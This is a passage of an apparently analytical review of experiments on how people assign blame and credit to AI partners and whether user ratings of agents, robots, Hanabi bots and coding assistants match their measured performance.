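Other studies found that people often blame themselves. *Stupid Computer or Stupid Me?* (Newswise, 2000) reported a poll of 600 people in which 71% said they blamed themselves when machines didn't work and 24% said they blamed the machines. *My Fault, Not AI's Fault* (Du, Lins and colleagues, 2024) reported an experiment on work with generative AI in which the 466 participants held mainly themselves accountable, after both failures and successes.

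A user can take most of the blame for failures and still have a self-serving bias, for example by accepting 60% of the blame for failures but claiming 80% of the credit for successes. To detect the bias, researchers have to compare how people divide responsibility after success and after failure.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, compared having an AI partner with having a human one. Across four studies, 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank. In the scenario, an audit traced a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, to the team but not to either member. In the first study, 302 people imagined being on the team and rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. They gave themselves an average of 47.8 when their partner was an AI system and 40.8 when it was a human colleague.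 In the third study, with 296 people, the averages were 58.9 and 48.5.

Nyilasy and colleagues considered whether working with AI threatens people's self-worth, leading them to admit mistakes to prove their value. The third study did not support this. People with an AI partner did not feel significantly more threatened, and those who felt more threatened took slightly less responsibility. These results count against threat as the reason for the extra self-blame. They are consistent with the self-esteem explanation of self-serving attribution, which predicts that threatened people will accept less blame.

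The paper argues that the effect is strong enough to override the self-serving bias, but its fourth study suggests that both occur. Some of the 601 participants imagined themselves on the team, while others judged an employee called Jo. With an AI partner, people gave Jo 64.1 points of responsibility and themselves 55.6. With a human partner, they gave Jo 55.1 and themselves 45.3. Having an AI partner raised the human's share in both cases, but people still gave themselves 8 to 10 points less than they gave Jo. None of the four studies included a success, so they don't show whether people would claim even more of the credit.

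*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports human data on both good and bad outcomes, from an experiment by Deng, Garg and Mobbs in which 764 people played a foraging game in pairs. Each player chose one of nine locations, and locations with more food had a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair foraged at the midpoint of their choices and shared the result equally. After each of 60 rounds, players divided the credit for a harvest or the blame for an attack between themselves and their partner, on a scale from 0 to 1.

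Players claimed more credit for shared successes than blame for shared failures, by 0.081 on average, which is roughly like claiming 54% of the credit and accepting 46% of the blame. The bias is small but well established, since the same people judged many wins and losses that they had helped to cause. Their judgments also reflected the facts, as the player who had chosen the riskier location accepted more of the blame after an attack. However, their partners were people, so the figure may not apply to work with an AI agent. Okada and colleagues also had copies of the language model Llama-3.3-70B play the game with one another and found a bias of only 0.031, so simulated users may understate this bias as well as outcome bias.

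### Whether the findings conflict

Most of these results are compatible. A user may accept more blame when working with an AI system than with a colleague, and still accept less blame for failures than credit for successes. The bank studies address the first claim, and the foraging game addresses the second.

*Following wrong suggestions* (2019) conflicts more directly with the bank studies, in which a machine increased people's sense of responsibility. Participants imagined acting on a suggestion that turned out to be wrong. They felt less responsible when it had come from a computer than from a person, although they reported no less regret or guilt. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that these participants knew where the error had come from, whereas the bank's audit did not establish this. If so, users would blame an agent for visibly bad advice and blame themselves when they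 couldn't tell what had gone wrong. This reading is tentative because the researchers had to exclude many participants and suspected that their scenarios seemed unnatural.

Perceived autonomy explains more of the differences. In the second bank study, 602 people rated the human employee's autonomy, relative to the partner's, higher when the partner was an AI than when it was a human. This statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points of extra responsibility. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) similarly reports that people judged the human to be the greater cause of an outcome when the human had set both the goal and the means, but the AI system to be the greater cause when it had chosen the means itself. Together with Serenko's results, these findings suggest that an agent that works alone for hours will get more of both the credit and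 the blame than one that only suggests the next step. Its ratings would then rise more after successes and fall more after failures, even if its work were no better or worse.

However, people may see more autonomy in a machine when that helps to excuse them. In *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2024), 391 people imagined that either they or someone called Alex had chosen a driving style for a self-driving car. In one story the car hit a pedestrian, and in the other it stopped in time. People rated the car's agency, such as its ability to sense its surroundings, at 3.9 out of 7 when it was their own and 3.5 when it was Alex's. They also blamed themselves a little less than they blamed Alex for the accident. The same bias could have affected the bank study, because its participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility.

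Users can also blame the wrong agent when they aren't trying to protect themselves. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people commanded a fleet in a naval game, with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw their final score only at the end of the game. Their changes of strategy in the next game suggest that they often failed to identify which decisions had caused a defeat and tended to blame one of the advisers. When several agents share a job, a low rating for one may reflect another's mistake.

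## Experiments that keep the agent the same

When two agents get different ratings, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the agents and how much from their users. Researchers can partly answer this by giving everyone the same agent. If its ratings vary with how well users did, or with what they had heard about it, differences between agents cannot be the reason.

Two studies use this reasoning, but they keep different things constant. In the first, a robot followed a script, so it gave the same advice whatever the user did. In the second, people used the same AI model after reading different descriptions of it. The quality of the model's work could still vary from person to person, because a language model responds to what each person types.

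### A robot with a fixed script

The simulated robot in Gurney and colleagues' study scouts each building before the user enters and reports whether it seems safe. The user then decides whether to put on protective gear. The gear protects against every threat, and entering a dangerous building without it is always fatal, but wearing it everywhere wastes time. In an early version of the game, putting the gear on took about 30 seconds, taking it off took another 30, and a death meant restarting the whole town (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*).

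Because the researchers scripted the robot's sensor readings, everyone who used the same version of the robot received the same sequence of right and wrong recommendations. If two of these users finished with different results, they had made different choices about when to follow the robot.

The data came from two earlier experiments on how a robot's explanations affect its users. In the first, each user searched 24 buildings over three missions. Some users had a robot that was always right, and others had one with a faulty camera that was right 80% of the time. The robots also differed in how they explained their recommendations. In the second experiment, each user searched 45 buildings in one mission with one of three robots that gave different explanations. Users rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, they did this after every mission,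 and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

Gurney and colleagues fitted this model to each trait:

rating = baseline + *b*₁ × share of correct choices + *b*₂ × share of advice followed + effect of the robot's version + error

A choice is correct if the user wears the gear in a dangerous building or goes without it in a safe one. Both shares run from 0 to 1, so the coefficient *b*₁ is the predicted difference in rating between a user who always chose correctly and one who never did, if both followed the same share of the advice and had the same version of the robot. If users judge only what the robot did, *b*₁ should be close to zero.

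| Trait | *b*₁, first experiment | *b*₁, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 3.016 (199 users) | 4.522 (159 users) |
| Ability | 0.122 (78 users) | 3.034 (159 users) |
| Integrity | 1.913 (199 users) | −0.707 (159 users) |

For benevolence, *b*₁ was clearly above zero in both experiments. Divided by the number of buildings, it comes to 0.13 points for each extra correct choice in the first experiment and 0.10 in the second. Users who did better thought the robot cared more about them, although it had treated everyone alike.

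The other traits gave weaker or mixed results. Only 78 users in the first experiment completed the ability questions, too few for a useful estimate. In the second, the ability coefficient was statistically significant, but adding the two shares to the model did not significantly improve its fit (p = 0.079). The integrity effect was significant in the first experiment and absent in the second. The researchers note that their integrity scale is noisy because it has only three items, but both experiments used the same scale, so its length does not explain why only one found an effect.

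Gurney and colleagues suggest that outcomes affected ratings of benevolence more than ratings of ability because people see benevolence as part of the robot's character but think its ability depends on the situation. The difference may also arise because users could see how often the robot was right but saw little in the game that showed whether it cared about them. However, the difference itself is uncertain, since the ability coefficient in the second experiment was two-thirds the size of the benevolence coefficient and the margins of error overlapped widely.

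### Which choices affected the rating

Take two users from the second experiment who followed the same share of the advice. One chose correctly in 80% of the buildings and the other in 60%. The model predicts that the first will rate the robot's benevolence higher by

0.20 × 4.522 = 0.90 points

The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.6 points, so the effect could be small or very large for a seven-point scale. The users' choices also left most of the variation in benevolence ratings unexplained. The robot's version alone explained 2.5% of it, and adding the two shares raised this to 11.4%.

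Two people can follow a robot's advice equally often and still make different numbers of correct choices, because they may follow different recommendations. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) describes what appears to be the same 45-building experiment, in which the robot made the same five mistakes for everyone. Suppose that two users each follow 31 of the 45 recommendations. One ignores all five bad ones and so makes 36 correct choices (80%), 31 by following good advice and five by ignoring bad advice. The other follows all five bad ones and only 26 good ones, and so makes 26 correct choices (58%). Users who follow the same number of recommendations can't differ by more than these ten choices, or about 22 percentage points. The gap of 20 percentage points is therefore close to the largest the game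 allows, and most pairs of users who followed the robot equally often would differ by less.

Since everyone faced the same five mistakes, the two shares together determine how many good and how many bad recommendations a user followed. This makes it possible to rewrite the model in those terms. The coefficient for advice followed, *b*₂, was −5.211. A user who follows a bad recommendation instead of ignoring it makes one fewer correct choice and follows one more piece of advice, so the predicted change in the benevolence rating is

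(−4.522 − 5.211) / 45 = −0.22 points

A user who follows a good recommendation instead of ignoring it makes one more correct choice and also follows one more piece of advice:

(4.522 − 5.211) / 45 = −0.02 points

In this experiment, nearly all of the effect came from the robot's five mistakes. Users who acted on them rated the robot lower than users who avoided them. Whether users followed its good advice made almost no difference to their ratings.

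This bears on whether users blame an agent for their own errors. The average user made 29.4 correct choices, but would have made 40 by always obeying the robot. At most five of the average user's roughly 16 mistakes can have come from following bad advice, so more than ten came from ignoring good advice. If users had blamed the robot for those mistakes, the ones who overruled it most often would have rated it lower, and they did not. Similarly, in Yang and colleagues' memory test, the final result affected trust after wrong advice but made no clear difference after correct advice.

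The asymmetry is less clear in the first experiment. The same calculation gives a loss of 0.17 points for following a bad recommendation and a gain of 0.08 points for following a good one, but these figures are rough because *b*₂ was not significantly different from zero.

### Other explanations for the correlation

Baron and Hershey decided which patients died in their stories, but the robot's users made their own choices, and those who chose well may have differed in other ways that also raised their ratings. For example, an attentive user might notice that the robot's camera had found nobody while its microphone had picked up unfriendly voices, and put on the gear. That user might also like the robot because its explanations were useful. Attention would then have caused both the good result and the high rating, so the two would correlate even if results didn't affect ratings.

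Personality is another possible explanation. Before the 45-building mission, users completed a questionnaire about how much they trust other people. Gurney and colleagues found that users who scored one point higher followed about 5 percentage points less of the robot's advice, although the questionnaire's creators had predicted that trusting people would follow more of it. The benevolence model does not include the questionnaire score, so it cannot rule out that trusting people both chose differently and gave different ratings.

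The first experiment's controls for the robot's version also look incomplete. The robots varied in two levels of ability and four kinds of explanation, making eight versions. The published statistics imply that the model had only four terms for them, enough to adjust for ability and explanation separately but not for particular combinations. Wang and colleagues found that the combination mattered a great deal among 140 users of the same kind of robot. Users with a faulty robot that explained nothing chose correctly 71.9% of the time and rated its ability 4.31 out of 7 on average. In each of the other five groups, users chose correctly at least 87% of the time and gave an average ability rating of at least 6.07. If benevolence ratings followed the same pattern, differences between robots produced part of the correlation in the first experiment. The second experiment avoids this problem because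 its model had enough terms to separate all three versions.

When a robot never errs, following its advice and choosing correctly are the same thing, so data from its users can't show which of the two affects ratings. About half of Wang and colleagues' users had such a robot, and among all the users, the share of choices that followed the advice and the share that were correct had a correlation of 0.957. This makes each coefficient's standard error about 3.4 times as large as it would be if the two shares were uncorrelated. The first experiment probably had much the same problem, which is a reason to give more weight to the second.

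It is also unclear whether users misused information at all. Gurney and colleagues accept that a rational user may consider the harm that bad recommendations cause. But users who followed more bad recommendations suffered more harm, and the model does not measure that harm separately. If the robot gave two users the same report that a building was safe, one who died might reasonably feel less well looked after than one who had worn the gear anyway. Whether or not the first user's lower rating is fair, a developer would be wrong to read it as a sign that this user had a worse robot.

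The data also don't show which mental process causes the effect. Gurney and colleagues compare it to the fundamental attribution error and suggest several possible causes. Failing may have put users in a bad mood that affected their ratings, or they may have found it more comfortable to blame the robot than themselves. They may also have reasoned differently after failures, thinking about what might have been instead of what caused the result. Failures that followed users overruling good advice had only a small effect on ratings. This counts somewhat against the first two explanations, since those failures should also have spoiled users' moods and given them something to excuse. To test the mood explanation directly, the researchers propose an experiment that changes users' moods while keeping their results similar.

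### One model, three descriptions

People usually hear about an AI model before they use it, from a launch announcement, a leaderboard or a colleague. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how what people hear affects their ratings, using 162 American crowdworkers. Each participant used one of six models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5 formed a bottom, middle and top tier, as did Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.

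Before starting, participants saw a page introducing a model from the same family. It showed the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of participants, the page described the model they were about to use. For another third, it described a better one, so their model was oversold. The rest read about a worse one, so theirs was undersold. Each pairing of real and described model had nine participants, and everyone had to pass a short comprehension check on the description.

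Participants then worked with the model for at least five minutes on each of three tasks. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job and invented funny phrases to fit sets of initials. The best entry in each task won $10. Before and after the session, participants rated how useful and easy to use the model was, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how intelligent it seemed, on a version of the Godspeed scale from 1 to 7. These were the average ratings before anyone had used a model:

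| Description | Usefulness and ease (1–5) | Perceived intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold group rated the agent 0.25 points higher than the undersold group for usefulness and ease, and 0.67 points higher for intelligence. Most of the difference in intelligence ratings came from underselling, which lowered the rating by 0.54 points compared with an accurate description. Overselling raised it by only 0.13, which could easily be chance. A third of the people in both groups had read about a middle-tier model, so descriptions of the best and worst models would presumably have produced a larger gap.

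Using the agent narrowed the gap between the groups' ratings. Participants who had read an exaggerated description lowered their ratings, those who had read an understated one raised them, and those who had read an accurate one lowered them slightly. The more exaggerated the description, the more the rating fell. This is good evidence that people correct their first impressions, but it does not show that those impressions last, because the same pattern would appear if the gap had disappeared completely.

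Morabito and colleagues report that the gap did not fully close, and conclude from this that at the end users are still rating the description. Their evidence for the remaining gap is weaker than for the initial one, because they show how much each group's ratings changed but give no statistical test of the difference that remained.

The oversold group had worse models on average than the undersold group, which makes any remaining gap in ratings harder to interpret, though in a way that favours the paper's conclusion. Overselling a model means describing it as a better one, so two-thirds of the oversold group had a bottom-tier model and nobody had a top-tier one. In the undersold group, two-thirds had a top-tier model and nobody had a bottom-tier one. If ratings depended only on performance, the undersold group should have given higher ratings, so any lead the oversold group kept was in spite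 of its worse models.

The same imbalance weakens another of the paper's findings. On the task with initials, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, and undersold participants were more likely to build on the model's suggestions. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the descriptions. But people with a weaker model may have had to ask again more often because its jokes were bad, regardless of which description they had read. Separating the two explanations would require comparing people who used the same model, not just the averages for each group.

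### Did the description affect the work?

GPT-5 scored each participant's finished work from 1 to 5 on four criteria, such as how persuasive the message was. Moving the real model up one tier raised the overall score by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). Moving its description up one step, from undersold to accurate or from accurate to oversold, raised the score by 0.14 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.276).

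The description may have had an effect even though the result was not significant. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval for each step of about −0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations. Going from undersold to oversold takes two steps, so the plausible range for the whole difference is about −0.2 to 0.8. Overselling is therefore unlikely to have harmed the work much, but it could have improved it by a fairly large amount. To show that the description made no important difference, researchers would need to decide how large a difference matters and have enough participants to rule out one of that size.

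The AI judge adds to the uncertainty. Three people also scored a sample of the work without knowing which model or description each participant had. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the average of the human scores for the pictures, but only 0.17 for the job messages and 0.16 for the initials. The model's tier made a significant difference only for the job messages and the initials, as the same image generator drew every picture.

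Morabito and colleagues defend the judge by noting that it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. But they compare the judge with the average of three people, and the people with one another in pairs. An average is less noisy than one person's score, so it should be easier to agree with. A fourth person who agreed with the other three as well as they agreed among themselves would have had a correlation with their average of about 0.39 for the messages and 0.33 for the initials. The judge's correlations were roughly half as high. Differences in people's taste in humour don't explain why the judge did worse than another person probably would have.

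GPT-5 was also one of the six models, so it sometimes judged work that participants had produced with its help. Its scores favored work from the GPT family over work from the Claude family by 0.18 points more than the human raters' scores did, though this difference may be chance (p = 0.07). Adjusting for model family did not change the effect of tier. But that adjustment would not remove a bias toward GPT-5's own style over GPT-3.5's, which would make the top tier look better than it was. Such a bias is less of a problem for the comparison between descriptions, because GPT-5 was not told what participants had read.

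### What predicted changes in the ratings

The paper's title is based mainly on its last analysis, of why some people's impressions improved with use while others' got worse. The quality of the work did not predict these changes. Its standardised coefficient, which is equivalent to a correlation here, was −0.01 for usefulness and ease and 0.11 for intelligence. Two other measures were much better predictors: whether participants said after each task that the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50, respectively), and how much their confidence in doing the tasks had grown (0.47 and 0.36).

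An unreliable measure of quality would produce a weak correlation even if users paid close attention to quality. Suppose the judge's scores correlate at 0.3 with the quality that users notice, and the judge's errors are unrelated to users' impressions. A true correlation of 0.5 between quality and changing impressions would then appear as 0.15. Both coefficients have a margin of error of about ±0.16, so 0.15 is well within the range for intelligence and at the edge of the range for usefulness and ease.

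More fundamentally, quality is a poor predictor of *changes* in ratings because people have no reason to change a rating when the work matches their expectations. Suppose one person expects excellent work from GPT-5 and gets it, while another expects poor work from GPT-3.5 and gets that. Both could rate their models perfectly accurately, and the analysis would still find no relationship, although the quality of the models' work is very different. A better test would compare the final ratings of people who read the same description but used different models.

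The two successful predictors had an advantage because they came from the same people and concerned the same experience as the opinions they predicted. Someone who says that a model exceeded expectations has almost said that their opinion of it improved. The paper treats confidence as independent of the model because it concerns the user's own abilities. But every item was about succeeding with the chatbot, for example whether the user could create the funniest acronyms "using the chatbot", so a person who thinks the chatbot is good has a reason to agree.

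Morabito and colleagues did not correct their p-values for the number of tests they ran, which raises the chance that some of the significant results are flukes. Instead, they rely on having found each main effect with both questionnaires. This gives some protection, but the same people answered both in the same session. If chance had put more of the enthusiastic people in the oversold group, their answers would have skewed the results of both questionnaires.

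A simple and rather strict correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.008 for the six comparisons of initial ratings. The gap in perceived intelligence between the oversold and undersold groups easily meets this threshold (p = 0.0009), but the gap in usefulness and ease does not (p = 0.029). The effect of model tier and the two strong predictors of changing impressions would also remain significant after a correction of this size. The lack of correction therefore weakens some details more than the main results, but how to interpret those results is the larger problem.

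The paper extends its conclusion to public leaderboards that rank models by users' preferences. But its participants rated a single model after being told its name. On most of Arena's leaderboards, users choose between two anonymous models, so descriptions like those in this experiment cannot directly favour either. Expectations could still affect users' choices if they recognise a model by its style, which the paper identifies as an open question.

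### Expectations about AI systems that do nothing

A stricter way to keep performance constant is to use a system that does not work. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues gave people word puzzles and told some of them that an AI system would adjust the difficulty to help them, for example by reading their physical state from a webcam. No such system existed, and everyone's puzzles were equally difficult.

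In the first experiment, with 369 people, those who believed they had help expected to do better. In the second, 100 people did the task both with and without the supposed help, and judged their own performance to be better when they thought they had it. Neither experiment found a significant difference in error rates but, as with the quality of work in the model-description study, this does not prove that belief had no effect on performance. People with higher expectations did solve more puzzles, although more able people may simply have expected more of themselves.

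These participants judged their own performance, not an agent's, but the result suggests a problem for user ratings. Someone who feels more capable with an AI system may credit the system even when it contributed nothing. A later experiment, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), found that people still believed in a sham AI system after using it, even when the researchers had described it negatively. This seems to conflict with Morabito and colleagues' finding that unflattering descriptions had a strong effect on participants. The results may differ because Morabito and colleagues' descriptions also compared the model with others in its family. People may assume that any AI system will help them and still believe that one is worse than another.

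Descriptions can also change how people see an agent's motives. MIT News reports an experiment in which researchers introduced the same mental-health chatbot as empathetic, neutral or manipulative. The introduction influenced how trustworthy, empathetic and effective people found the chatbot, and how they talked to it. Its replies depended on what users wrote, so people who expected manipulation and wrote guardedly may have had worse conversations. Their lower ratings would then partly reflect what the chatbot did, even though everyone used the same one.

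High expectations can lower ratings when a product disappoints. Kosch and colleagues describe a study by Michalco and colleagues in which people saw other players' ratings of a video game before trying it. Good ratings made people more positive about games that lived up to them, but more negative about games that were not enjoyable. A company that oversells a poor agent may therefore get worse ratings than one that describes it honestly.

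Users also form expectations from other agents they have used. Moradinezhad and Solovey (2021) had people work with two sets of virtual agents. People trusted a cooperative agent significantly more if the other set had included an uncooperative one than if both sets had been cooperative. An agent's rating can therefore rise because the user has recently worked with a worse one.

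## Experiments that compare agents by rating and by results

Someone choosing between agents needs to know whether the one with the higher average rating also gets better results. To test this, researchers give people several agents, record the results and check whether ratings and results rank the agents in the same order. Studies of a single agent cannot answer the question, because they only show how ratings vary among its users.

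### A clear preference without a clear difference in score

Several of these experiments use Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In the two-player version, the players build a pile of cards for each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to point out every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. The game ends the third time someone plays a card that doesn't fit. The score is the number of cards on the piles, up to 25. The players may not talk, so each has to work out what the other meant by a hint.

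In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 adults each played three games with SmartBot, which follows rules written by a programmer, and three with Other-Play, which learned the game by trial and error. The researchers did not tell the players which agent was which, and balanced the order so that practice would not favour either.

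Scores with the two agents did not differ detectably (p = 0.709), but in direct comparisons participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted it more, understood it better, found it more reliable and thought it was the better Hanabi player.

Other-Play's training was meant to prevent private signals that only its copies would understand. Some versions still use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard their fifth card, a convention a human partner has no way of knowing. Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner prevents.

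Three players reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one short of a perfect score. Their totals over three games with each agent were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference, even though they had scored more with Other-Play. Each played only six games, and the luck of the deck affects every score, so they may have had good reason to think SmartBot was better than its results.

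Players' ratings of how well the team was playing and how well the game had gone were weakly correlated with the score (0.275 and 0.280). Their ratings of the agent's own play were not significantly correlated with it. This doesn't necessarily mean those ratings were inaccurate, because the score is a task outcome that also depends on the player and the cards. The study had no independent measure of how well the agent played in each game, so it can't show how accurate the ratings of the agent were.

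Mental workload was the only comparison without a clear winner. Some participants found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One remarked, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." For these participants, low effort reflected a bad user experience, although it usually counts as part of a good one.

### What 29 players can show

Siu and colleagues conclude that the teams achieved similar scores, but they only failed to detect a difference, which does not show that there was none. They give no confidence interval for the difference between the agents. They report that players scored 5.3 points more in their second set of games than in their first, and the test statistic implies a standard error of about 2 points for that difference. The comparison between agents divides the same games in half by agent instead of by order, so its standard error was probably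 similar.

If so, the experiment would have missed a true difference of 3 points about two times in three. That difference matters in a game with a maximum score of 25, and it could have favoured either agent. SmartBot may have been the better partner, in which case the average preference and the average result would agree.

The study gives much stronger evidence for the preference than for equal scores. It shows that people can strongly prefer one agent when the difference in results is too small to detect with 29 players, but the preferred agent may still have been better.

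### Eight agents and 241 players

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 241 people each played with two agents drawn at random from a pool of eight. They played four games with each agent, the first for practice, and again did not know which agents they had. They earned $1 for every point of their average score. After playing with each agent, they rated six statements about teamwork, such as "The bot is predictable", and the researchers added up these responses to get a teamwork rating out of 35.

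The correlation between game score and teamwork rating was 0.350. One of the eight agents made random legal moves, and players scored badly with it and disliked it. Without that agent, the correlation fell to 0.203, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Ten extra points in the game were associated with only about two extra points of teamwork rating.

Part of the reason is that the researchers did not design the rating to measure results. Their questionnaire included the statement "The bot is playing well", but they left it out of the total. A player can correctly rate a predictable agent high for teamwork even if the agent plays poorly.

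A weak correlation across individual players also does not mean that ratings put the agents in the wrong order. Suppose that five agents achieve average scores of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, and that luck and skill scatter individual scores around each average with a standard deviation of 6. Suppose also that users judge only how good the agent is on average, but that differences in taste scatter their ratings with a standard deviation of 7. The correlation between score and rating across users would be

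8 / √(44 × 57) = 0.16

The variance of the agents' average scores is 8, the variance of all the scores is 44 (8 + 36), and the variance of all the ratings is 57 (8 + 49). With enough users, the average ratings would still rank all five agents perfectly.

Ratings can also correlate with results. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) reports on 21 games that people played with an AI teammate. Those who won rated the team's cohesion at 2.82 out of 6 on average, and those who lost or drew rated it at 1.94. This correlation does not show which of several agents is best.

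The Hanabi agents' average results are therefore more informative than the correlation across players. Three of the eight agents were trained with off-belief learning, which teaches an agent to rely on what the cards and hints reveal instead of on private signals. Their ratings agreed with their results with people. They received some of the highest teamwork ratings, and people scored higher with them than with Other-Play or Any-Play, two learned agents with low ratings.

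The agents ranked differently in tests without people. When the researchers paired each agent with unrelated AI agents, Other-Play and Any-Play scored highest, at 16.4 and 16.1. The most advanced off-belief agent scored only 13.5, although it scored highest of all with copies of itself, at 24.2. A developer choosing an agent to partner with people would have chosen better by the ratings than by the scores with unrelated AI agents.

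Siu and colleagues also claim that an agent's average score with other AI agents predicts its rating better than its score with the people doing the rating. With the random agent included, the correlation with rating was 0.447 for an agent's score with copies of itself and 0.350 for its score with people. But the first correlation uses an average over many games, while the second uses each person's own results, which contain far more luck. Luck weakens a correlation, so a fair comparison would use each agent's average score with people.

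Players in the larger study did not show the first study's clear preference for SmartBot over Other-Play, and gave the two agents similar teamwork ratings. This is probably because they had less experience with Hanabi. In the first study, 19 of the 29 players rated their experience above 5 out of 7, while in the second only 93 of the 241 rated theirs 4 or higher. The novices in the first study had also rated the two agents similarly. Which agent gets the higher rating can therefore depend on who rates them.

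### Why visible mistakes are costly

In the 2025 experiment, players could press a button whenever their partner made a "questionable" move. Of the presses after an agent played a card, 43% were for cards that the agent's information showed would not fit. Of the presses after an agent discarded a card, 13% were for cards that its information showed were playable. In games between AI agents, each of these errors made up about 1% of moves or less, except that the random agent discarded playable cards more often.

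A player can recognise such a mistake at once, without looking several moves ahead, and the mistake may waste a hint that the player has just used a turn to give. As in Yang and colleagues' memory test, reacting more strongly to failure than to success is not necessarily an error, though Siu and colleagues suggest that a general tendency to weigh bad events more heavily than good ones partly explains this reaction.

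Leaving out the random agent, they estimate that discarding a card known to be playable in one more turn out of every hundred goes with a drop of 9 points in the teamwork rating. Playing a card known to be playable in one more turn out of every hundred goes with a rise of only 0.6 points. This looks like an enormous asymmetry, but none of these seven agents made the bad discard in more than about 0.5% of turns. The difference between the best and worst of them corresponds to about

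0.5 × 9.0 = 4.5 points

The share of turns in which they made the good play ranged from 6.7% to 13.1%, which corresponds to

6.4 × 0.64 = 4.1 points

Each bad discard did more harm, but the two kinds of move mattered about equally across the agents people played with. Both estimates are also only correlations among seven agents that differed in many other ways.

Ratings will be least fair to agents whose good moves look like mistakes. Siu and colleagues mention "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Observers first thought the move was an error and later recognised it as the turning point of the game. A user who rated an agent immediately after such a move would mark it down for a good move.

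### When one agent is much better

Ratings and results are more likely to agree when the gap in performance is large, as the weighted-sum model predicts. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people each played with three AI partners. The partner with the highest average score (476, against 370 and 356 for the others) was also the first choice of 73% of players. Of the other two, the lower-scoring partner was the first choice of more players, 10 against 8, but this difference and the difference in their scores are both small enough to be chance.

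*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports similar results from 119 participants. Its new agent scored significantly higher than two older ones, and people rated it significantly higher than one of them for trust and for how smoothly the team worked. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), people also generally rated the agent with the better scores favourably. However, all three papers introduced the agent that did best. Researchers have more reason to publish a new agent that succeeds on both measures, so papers like these probably make agreement between ratings and scores look more common than it is.

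### Coding assistants

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the coding models that programmers like best also save them the most time. In the study, 243 programmers, mostly students, solved short tasks for 35 minutes. Some had no AI help, and the others used one of seven models through either a chat window or autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types. The models could not see the task description unless the programmer typed it in. Programmers without AI help averaged 400 seconds per task.

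| Model | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Helpfulness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 4.2 |

The times and the helpfulness ratings combine the chat and autocomplete versions of each model. GPT-3.5 ranked first on all three measures. Of the two CodeLlama models, the larger one (34b) saved more time but was less popular.

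Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences do not correlate with performance, but three models are very few for such a general claim. The evidence that preference and performance rank the two CodeLlama models in opposite orders is also mixed. Programmers using the chat version of the larger model were 22.8% faster than those using the smaller one, with a confidence interval from 2.8% to 38.7%. Programmers accepted 5% of the larger model's suggestions and 9% of the smaller model's, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.19).

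Programmers' comments help explain the low acceptance rate. Of those who commented on the larger CodeLlama's autocomplete, 54% complained that it lacked context, compared with 32% for the smaller model and 28% for GPT-3.5. Its suggestions often had little to do with the existing code or were in the wrong programming language. In chat, the larger CodeLlama took about 10 seconds to respond, twice as long as the other models. The delay annoyed people, though it did not measurably slow their work.

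A suggestion in the wrong language is a failure, so programmers were right to reject it. But acceptance rates count every suggestion equally, regardless of its value. A model that provides one complete, correct function in twenty attempts may save more time than one that often finishes a variable name correctly. Programmers also accept some suggestions only to see them properly formatted, and then delete them.

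The researchers therefore checked whether accepted code was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Code from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama remained more often than code from the smaller CodeLlama, which matches the time savings. This measure doesn't require programmers to give an opinion, but it covers only code they accepted.

The form of assistance also affected the ratings. Programmers rated chat as significantly more helpful than autocomplete, although they took fairly similar amounts of time with each. GPT-4o chat got the highest rating, 6.9, but its users were not significantly faster than users of GPT-3.5 chat, which got 6.3. That comparison is less reliable because the researchers added GPT-4o later and did not randomly assign people to it.

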